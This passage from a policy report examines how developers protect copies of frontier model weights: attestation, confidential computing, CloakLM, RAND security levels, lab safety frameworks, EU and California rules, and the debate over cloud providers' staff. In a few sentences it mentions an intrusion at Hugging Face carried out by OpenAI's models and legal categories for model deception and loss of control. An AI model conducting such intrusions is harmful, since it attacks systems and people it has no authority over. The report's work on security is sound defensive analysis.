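The proof starts with a secret signing key that the manufacturer builds into the processor. When the protected environment starts, the hardware computes a hash of each component of the environment's software, including the firmware and operating system.

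The server then requests the decryption key from the key service. The service replies with a fresh random number, and the processor signs a report, called the attestation, that contains this number and the measurements. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report signed when the machine was running different software.

Next, the key service uses the manufacturer's certificates to check that the signature comes from a genuine chip. It compares the measurements with a list of software that the developer has approved and rejects versions with known flaws. The GPU, which has its own signing key and firmware, goes through a similar check.

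If everything matches, the key service encrypts the decryption key so that only the protected environment can read it. The environment decrypts the weights in protected memory and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted link. The cloud company can still turn the server off or delete the files, but its administrators should not be able to read the weights through the ordinary management software.

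This makes the list of approved software as sensitive as the key, because someone who can add a program to the list can have the key released to that program. The developer also has to update the list whenever it fixes the inference software, which can happen several times a year. If it leaves an old version on the list, a server running that version can still pass the check despite its known flaws.

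Attestation shows which software is running but not whether it is safe. An approved version of vLLM with an undiscovered flaw would pass every check, and an outsider who exploited the flaw would be inside the protected environment with the decrypted weights.

### Support on AI chips, overhead and use

NVIDIA supports confidential computing on its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. According to Jain and colleagues, the hardware encrypts data on the link between the CPU and the GPU, and on the NVLink connections between GPUs in the same protected group. It does not encrypt the GPU's own memory, including the weights stored there, because decrypting them at every access would slow the calculations too much. It does control which programs can read that memory.

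The largest protected group that Jain and colleagues list is NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, which covers a full rack. A model that fits in one rack can run entirely inside the group, but a training job on thousands of GPUs has to send shards between racks over networks outside it. The developer would need to encrypt this traffic separately. One machine without support for confidential computing breaks the protection for the whole job.

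Jain and colleagues cite increases of roughly 10–20% in response times, though the slowdown varies with the workload. A 2025 study by Chrapek and colleagues, one of the two sources for that range, measured a smaller loss of 4–8% in throughput on NVIDIA's H100. Even this smaller loss would be a substantial expense for a laboratory that spends billions of dollars on inference, but it is probably small compared with the cost of losing a leading model.

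Most inference still runs without this protection, according to Jain and colleagues. OpenAI called in 2024 for AI chips that would keep weights encrypted until they reached an attested GPU. In 2025, Anthropic published research on confidential inference with the security company Pattern Labs, and Google announced that customers could run Gemini on their own premises, using Blackwell systems with confidential computing. The technology is especially useful on customers' premises, because the customer controls the building and the machines while Google wants to keep the weights secret. Confidential computing was not among the ten notable controls in Anthropic's February 2026 report, which is weak evidence that it was not yet central to the company's defences.

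Academic teams showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a server could break some of the protections on Intel and AMD processors, including attestation. The attacks also affected NVIDIA's GPU protection, because it works together with a protected processor. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind. NVIDIA said that physical security controls reduced the risk.

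These replies are consistent with the products' stated limits, but they leave a gap in protection for a developer that rents servers. Confidential computing is supposed to keep out the cloud company's technicians, among others, but some technicians can touch the machines. The developer therefore still has to trust the company's guards, cameras and staff checks, which it would have to provide itself in its own data centre.

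### CloakLM

Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM to protect weights from someone outside the inference software who copies the raw contents of GPU memory or the data being sent to it. Software normally stores weights in large, orderly blocks, which makes a raw copy easier to interpret. CloakLM loads the layers in a random order, scatters their pieces across the memory and adds meaningless traffic to the link between processor and GPU. The inference software keeps a map of where the pieces are, so the model runs as usual.

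The researchers tested CloakLM on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. With the normal memory arrangement, they could reassemble up to 11 GB of weights from a memory copy within eight hours. With CloakLM, they could not reassemble even 64 MB in the same time. They measured no slowdown in answering when the system rearranged the memory only occasionally, and each rearrangement took 1.5 to 3 seconds.

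The added traffic lengthened loading by about 9 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter model and 36 seconds for the largest. At that rate, a one-trillion-parameter model would take roughly 19 extra minutes to load, although loading on many GPUs in parallel might shorten this. The delay would cancel much of the benefit of the fast loading methods that providers use to start new replicas. A provider could leave out the extra traffic and keep the other two protections.

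The evidence for secrecy is limited. The researchers aimed to make recovering the model cost more than training an equivalent one, but an eight-hour test cannot establish this. Their other security test used a small image classifier, and they simulated intercepting data on its way to the GPU instead of using real hardware. They describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy" and acknowledge that determined adversaries may adapt.

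CloakLM does not protect weights if an intruder controls the server's operating system or can read the map of the memory. It also does not protect the files on the server's disk or weights in training. It could add a useful layer of protection on hardware without confidential computing, or make the unencrypted GPU memory of a protected server harder to exploit, but it does not replace encryption.

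### Which copies each measure covers

No single measure protects weights from the first checkpoint to the last inference server.

| Measure | Copies it helps protect | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Egress limits | All copies inside the secured environment | Copies on laptops or partners' systems, stolen drives, approved transfer routes |
| Forensic watermarks | Marked copies, after a theft | Stolen weights that the owner cannot inspect |
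| Inference verification | Replicas that answer users | Checkpoints, backups, development machines, other routes out of the server |
| Encryption at rest | Stored checkpoints, exported files, backups, disk caches | Files opened by an authorized account, weights in memory |
| Encryption in transit | Weights moving between machines | The machines at both ends |
| Confidential computing | Running replicas, especially on partners' servers | Physical attacks, flaws in approved software, traffic outside the protected group |
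| CloakLM | Weights in GPU memory | A compromised server, files on disk |

Development machines benefit least from these measures. A fixed list of approved programs would interfere with researchers' experiments, and encryption at rest does not restrict people who have permission to read the files. An egress limit still helps if the machine is inside the secured environment, but it cannot stop someone carrying away a drive.

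Encryption protects weights less well against authorized staff, because somebody has to run the key service, approve software and repair the system when a legitimate server fails its checks. A developer can divide these powers so that the person who approves a program cannot also release a key to it. Anthropic requires a second person to approve employees' access to weights and ends that access automatically after a limited time. Its 2025 standard still does not cover threats from insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. Egress limits and encryption are strongest against people without such access.

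## What laboratory policies, standards and laws require for copies of weights

No general law limits how many copies of its weights a developer may keep, or where. Developers mainly use RAND's non-binding security levels and their own policies. The European Union has added a voluntary code backed by a binding law, and California requires large developers to publish their security practices and follow them. Most of these documents treat the weights as a single asset, so readers must infer how they apply to a backup or a copy on a partner's server.

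### RAND's attackers and security levels

In its 2024 study, RAND built a scale by sorting hacking operations into five classes, based on the people, time and money behind them, and describing a set of defences that should stop each class.

| Class of attacker | Rough resources for one operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
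| Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 |
| Leading state-level institutions in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
| The most capable institutions in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

RAND expects a system at any of the first four security levels to stop most operations of the matching class. For SL5, it requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system does this. The classes are thresholds on a continuum, so an operation with 30 people and $3 million falls somewhere between the third and fourth classes.

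To judge what each class of attacker could do, RAND compiled 38 ways of obtaining weights, in nine categories: running unauthorized code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing the main security system, AI-specific attacks, gaining access to data or networks, physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence. RAND kept a method if it found evidence of real use, if most experts who commented thought the method was new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that were not public.

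The experts then scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. RAND showed them the draft scores, collected corrections and held workshops where they could debate the scores in person. The published scores are rounded averages. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong, so a score that nobody disputed may rest on very few opinions.

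RAND interviewed 32 experts, and their answers were also a main source for the defences at each level. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them in information security, and another four had previously worked at such companies. The rest were six government security specialists, six experts from the security industry and two specialists in insider threats. More than half therefore had experience inside AI companies, which helps make the defences realistic, but some of them worked for the companies that would have to pay for those defences. RAND reports significant disagreements among the experts and warns that not all of them supported every recommendation.

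The levels are therefore informed judgements, and RAND did not test them by having ten professionals attack a laboratory built to SL3. The budgets may also be out of date, because the classes specify numbers of people and AI agents can now do part of the work. The intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models suggests that an operation may now need fewer professionals than it did in 2024. A laboratory whose defences have not changed since 2024 may now stop fewer of the attackers its level was meant to stop.

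### What the levels ask about copies

Three of RAND's recommendations directly concern copies. RAND advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access, reduce the number of people who can reach the weights, and harden the interfaces through which people and programs use the model.

RAND lists permitted interfaces among the requirements for SL3. It calls services that let people work with a model without handing over its weights copy-resistant interfaces. They suit weights because nobody can memorize a terabyte of numbers, though an engineer can memorize a model's architecture, and because most work with a model doesn't require free access to the whole file. A researcher comparing answers to two prompts needs only the answers, and one studying the model's internal calculations needs the results for particular inputs.

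A developer can centralize its copies of the weights and still keep many replicas. A cluster of 250 identical inference machines can be one system, with one set of access rules and one log, while a copy on a researcher's laptop adds another system to monitor. By this reasoning, a developer would gain more from removing copies on development machines than from running fewer inference servers. The recommendation to centralize is harder to follow when a developer serves its model through several cloud companies in many regions, or sends new weights to rollout machines on another continent every few minutes.

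Anthropic's published plans suggest that copy-resistant interfaces are hard to introduce. In October 2024, Anthropic described non-binding plans for security controls, including research tools that work without direct access to weights. Employees who still needed temporary access would have to give a reason and use a hardware security key. The company also planned to install decoys, including fake model weights, which legitimate users have no reason to open.

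Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of past goals, lists seven candidate projects from February 2026. One was a pilot in which everyone would use the company's models through programming interfaces instead of raw weights, even for research and training. Anthropic chose two other projects, so some of its research or training work probably still used raw weights at that point. A training job has to change the weights and cannot work only with the model's answers.

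### Work towards SL5

In 2024, RAND did not think any developer could reach SL5 soon, or without help from national security agencies. It recommended starting early on the parts that would take longest: physical limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights, hardware that runs a model without releasing the weights, and fully isolated networks for training and research.

Some of this work has begun, including RAND's 2026 design for inference data centres. The SL5 Task Force, the industry group that Thiergart co-leads, tries to ensure that a laboratory could adopt SL5 quickly if a model turned out to need it. Neither effort has yet produced a public example of a laboratory working at SL5.

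Anthropic's prototypes are the best-documented attempt by a developer to build isolated environments. The company originally planned to simulate isolated networks on a very small scale, with matching physical security and narrow permitted connections that it calls "green lines". It set a deadline of May 2026 for an inventory of the necessary parts, then moved it to September to free staff for a broad programme of ordinary improvements. By October, it had the inventory and had started to put some of the controls into its working systems. Anthropic defended the delay by arguing that the ordinary improvements would do more for safety in the near term. This seems reasonable, because an isolated network gives little protection if weights can still leave by a carelessly managed route outside it. But the delay also shows how easily staff can be moved from work on a distant threat to more immediate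 work.

A laboratory preparing for SL5 also has to protect knowledge that is not in the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extends the five levels to the techniques and design knowledge behind a model. It lists 44 ways such insights could leak, many of them through people, such as in a casual conversation or a conference talk. Unlike weights, which can be kept on a few secured servers, insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories.

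The scales for weights and insights are separate but related. A developer might choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights. Protecting insights more strictly than weights would not make sense, because access to a model's weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make it. A checkpoint that includes the run's configuration holds both weights and insights, so it needs the stricter of the two protections.

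Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the two highest levels to change how a laboratory works, through shielded facilities, government-style vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. They advise any developer that might need these levels to plan the slowest items now. Vetting staff and building a shielded data centre take longer than buying more storage, which an organization can do in weeks.

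### What three laboratories promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that ties stronger protection to more dangerous abilities. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. This section describes the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Later revisions may differ in detail.

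#### Anthropic

Anthropic's policy lists the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic mentions RAND's SL4 only in its recommendations. It thinks the industry would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare specialists needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. However, it says the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. Companies inside such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. For less capable models, which could help people with basic training make known kinds of biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft.

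Anthropic promises to maintain or improve ASL-3, the standard it introduced with Claude Opus 4, but does not promise SL4. For automated research, it also promises experimental security projects and central records of all critical development work. It would use AI to search these records for signs of theft or sabotage.

Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research as soon as early 2027. Its broad security programme aims to complete a "strong majority" of the listed improvements by July 1, 2027. The company expects to have met most of its goals by the time such a system exists, but its own dates allow for the system to arrive several months before the security target.

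This policy addresses integrity more clearly than RAND's 2024 study does. Its recommendations cover harm from modified weights as well as stolen ones, and for automated research they extend to employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. Someone with that much authority could order a change to a model without breaking into anything, so the policy recommends dividing and monitoring access inside the company.

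About once a year, a third party reviews only whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, so it can confirm that the company published a report on time without testing whether its weights are safe. Outsiders also review some of the Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Anthropic must get an outside review when a report covers models able to automate AI research and the public version omits information readers need to assess the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can also request one. These reviewers see nearly everything, must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their criticism.

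That second kind of review could examine how the company protects its copies, but it remains largely optional for models below the threshold. By October 2026, Anthropic had also said that it had recently committed to embedding independent evaluators inside the company, with deeper access than outside testers usually have.

#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 framework divides dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical. A model rated High needs security controls as well as safeguards against misuse. The framework's appendix describes security controls in general terms, including layered defences, minimal access rights, review of system changes, monitoring, and regular audits by independent security firms. Because it lists these audits, the framework is the most explicit of the three about having outsiders check security itself. However, OpenAI presents the appendix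 as illustrative, and the audits need not be public.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels most directly. Its September 2025 framework recommends SL2 for models that reach its first thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. It recommends SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for those that could automate it. The company agrees with Anthropic on the last point. Like Anthropic, it describes its levels as recommendations for the whole industry, because one careful developer does little for society if others leave similar models exposed.

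All three companies therefore make some allowance for their competitors. OpenAI can adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The argument about collective risk is sound for decisions about whether to release a model but weaker for basic security, because a developer that stores its old checkpoints safely loses little to a rival that doesn't.

| Subject | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
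|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints, backups and inference servers | No separate rules | No separate rules | No separate rules |
| Copies held by partners | An officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy | General controls on suppliers | No separate rules |
| Tampering with weights | In the industry recommendations, beside theft | Indirectly, through review of system changes | Not a separate goal; the levels address exfiltration |
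| Outside check of security | Yearly review of procedures; review of Risk Reports in some cases | Independent audits, among the illustrative controls | No required audit |

An outsider who reads only these three documents cannot tell whether a company counts a forgotten checkpoint on a partner's server as a breach of its policy. The laboratories may still protect such copies, even though the documents lack rules for them. Internal policies are longer than public ones, and a detailed public list of storage sites would help a thief. A framework can also cover backups without naming them, because a backup contains the same weights.

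Anthropic's recent policy changes have made it harder for outsiders to check the company, because they leave fewer fixed requirements to check it against. Earlier versions of the policy specified controls for future safety levels. Anthropic now finds such lists "overly rigid" and prefers that a developer argue its case for each level of ability. Flexible wording can be applied to new threats, and a good argument might cover copies that nobody thought to list.

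### The European code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for a register of every copy of a model's weights, which none of the laboratory frameworks requires. Independent experts wrote the code for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, which the EU's AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

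Signatories agree to protect a model throughout its life, until they publish its parameters or securely delete them. Each first sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. An earlier draft required at least RAND's SL3. The final text doesn't specify a level, but the attackers it describes are close to those covered by SL3.

An appendix then lists measures for unreleased parameters. Several of them correspond directly to the copies a developer makes.

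| Measure in the code | Copies it affects most |
|---|---|
| A secure internal register of all devices and locations that store parameters | Checkpoints, backups, caches, development machines, partners' systems |
| Access controls, with alerts when someone copies parameters to an unmanaged device | Laptops and personal storage |
| Encryption in storage and transport | Stored files and transfers between sites |
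| Decryption only for legitimate use, into memory that does not persist | Files that servers unpack while loading |
| Confidential computing, where appropriate | Running replicas |
| Restricted and inspected premises | Data centres and sensitive offices |
| Hardened interfaces, and fewer people with any other kind of access | Research and inference systems |

The register is the most useful item for this purpose, because every other measure depends on knowing which machines to cover. The register would include the backup of a researcher's workstation and a copy in a cloud company's regional storage. It is less clear whether it would include weights held only in the memory of running chips, since the code treats storage and use separately. A developer that serves a model from thousands of machines could reasonably record the cluster as one location and use its scheduling software to track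 the individual machines.

The code requires a record of only the devices and locations that hold copies. After a breach like the one at Fireworks, a developer would also need to know each copy's version, holder and deletion date.

Developers may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose, and may phase measures in as a model becomes more capable. The commitment also exempts any model less capable than one whose parameters are already public. This follows RAND's reasoning that securing particular copies has no value once anyone can download the model. A company therefore no longer has to protect a closed model under the code once a more capable open model exists, even though the closed model's files may contain knowledge from private training data.

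The code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of these models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A company can show that it complies by following the code, and one that has not signed must show it by other means. The obligations began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

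Signatories also send the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them, a report on each model that describes their security measures. The public may see only a summary. After a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of a model's parameters, the company must send its first report within five days of learning that the model was involved.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to developers of such models whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

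Such a developer has to write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects, including how it secures unreleased model weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Because "unreleased" describes the weights, it should include those of a model that the public can use only through a company's servers.

The statute lets developers choose their own defences. It does not require a register, encryption or any particular security level, and a vague framework may satisfy it. It binds developers by requiring them to follow the framework they publish. If a company breaks its own framework, only the state's attorney general can seek the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. This makes published promises more reliable, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them general.

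Anthropic says in its scaling policy that it addresses requirements such as those of California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents. A breach of the scaling policy therefore does not automatically violate California law. It would matter legally only if the compliance framework contained the same promise, or if the company had misled people about it.

The reporting duty is much narrower than the duty to publish. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorized access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The definition also covers catastrophic harm, loss of control that injures someone, and certain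 deceptive behaviour by a model.

Suppose that an intruder copies the unreleased weights of a leading model and keeps them private, and nobody gets hurt.

| Question | EU code and AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the developer report the theft? | Yes, if the breach is serious, within five days | Not as a theft of weights |
| Must it have known where its copies were? | Yes, if it signed the code and kept the standard register | Only if its own framework promised this |
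| Can a regulator punish poor security? | Yes, under the general duty of adequate protection | Yes, if the developer broke its published framework |
| Highest ordinary penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $300 million, which is 300 times the Californian maximum for a single violation. The European regime is therefore stricter on paper, but it is very new. Regulators have not yet applied it to a public case of stolen frontier weights, so it is unclear how they would.

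Both regimes place their duties on the model's developer, so a hosting company that only runs other people's models would usually fall outside them, even if it holds complete copies. The developer has to pass its obligations on to the host by contract, and Notion's experience with Fireworks shows how much can depend on whether the host complies.

### The dispute over cloud providers' staff

A promise to protect weights from a list of attackers is hard to interpret when the owner of the data centre holding them could be one of those attackers. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued there in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic was breaking its own standard by placing Claude's weights in other companies' data centres.

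Habryka relied on the wording of version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Its ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attackers' attempts to steal weights, and the attackers in scope included corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host Claude, and Habryka inferred from the regions where they offer it that the weights were in many of their ordinary data centres. He argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's own team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could obtain the weights without much difficulty. As evidence that the hardware was not ready to prevent this, he cited Anthropic's paper on confidential inference, which described protections that data centres did not yet commonly have.

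He estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would consider an attempt to steal the weights worth the risk within a year, and he did not call Anthropic's use of their data centres especially reckless. He objected that Anthropic had promised more in its policy than it could deliver, and that a policy with such flexible terms would not constrain the company later.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections to all its deployments, including those in the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, said instead that the threat was out of scope, because the May 2025 revision had excluded "sophisticated insiders" and he read that term to include people at partner companies with authorized access to weights. He cited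 the US government's general definition of insider threats, which covers more than a company's own employees.

The disagreement was then about what kind of access makes someone an insider. The 2025 text defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights. Read literally, this might include many data-centre staff. Habryka estimated 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky said he had in mind people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and did not believe that thousands of people at partners had such access. He was unsure why the policy used the broader wording.

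Karnofsky's clarification narrows the group of insiders whom the policy excludes. The group no longer includes an executive or technician who can reach the machines but isn't authorized to use the weights. Such a person, acting for a rival company, looks much like the corporate spy whom the policy promised to stop. Karnofsky said these people would probably find it difficult to copy the weights, though he was not personally confident of that. If he was right, Anthropic met its standard because copying was technically difficult, and the definition of an insider matters less.

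Another participant defended the technical point that standing beside a server does not give someone access to the data it holds. Amazon built its Nitro system, which runs its cloud servers, so that no employee has an administrator account that can read customers' data. The security company NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gap in that claim. Habryka replied that defences against remote administrators do not necessarily withstand a team with unlimited access to the hardware. The academic attacks on protected processors in 2025 support his caution, but they do not show that anyone could take Claude's weights from a guarded data centre without being noticed. The review of Amazon's system is also not evidence about the security of Google's or Microsoft's.

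Habryka has the stronger case on the wording. The policy listed corporate espionage teams without exempting those of Anthropic's hosts, and most readers would take "insiders" in a company's policy to mean its own people. In its changelog, which is still in the 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic justified the exclusion by the "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of stealing a model. That reasoning fits its own staff better than the staff of three cloud companies. Karnofsky is more persuasive on the size of the risk. ASL-3 was mainly a response to small groups seeking help with weapons, and a cloud company that stole from a major customer would risk prosecution and the loss of its other customers' trust.

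Anthropic removed the disputed wording in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy replaced the detailed standard with the more general approach it uses now. Karnofsky had earlier said that he would argue for a clarification and that so much specific detail was probably a mistake. The company still says it hopes and expects to be highly protected against most attackers, but its current policy has no list of attackers that an outsider could use to check the claim. Anthropic is also building its own data centres and added goals for their physical security in October 2026, though it will presumably continue to sell Claude through its partners.

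A few facts would settle whether Anthropic met the 2025 standard:

- Whom the policy's drafters meant by "insider" in May 2025, and whether any document from that time mentions cloud companies.
- How many people at each host had authorized access to the weights, and how many others could reach the machines in person or through administrative software.
- Whether those machines ever held the weights in a form that the host's staff could read, and who controlled the decryption keys.
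- Whether Anthropic could see reliable records of physical access, or had to trust the host's account of it.
- Whether an independent team with the host's level of access had tried to obtain a test model's weights, and what happened.

Anthropic could answer the first question from its own files but would need the cloud companies' cooperation to answer the others. Its yearly review of procedures would not cover them. An external reviewer of a Risk Report could ask about current arrangements and publish a conclusion without revealing where the machines are or how they are protected.
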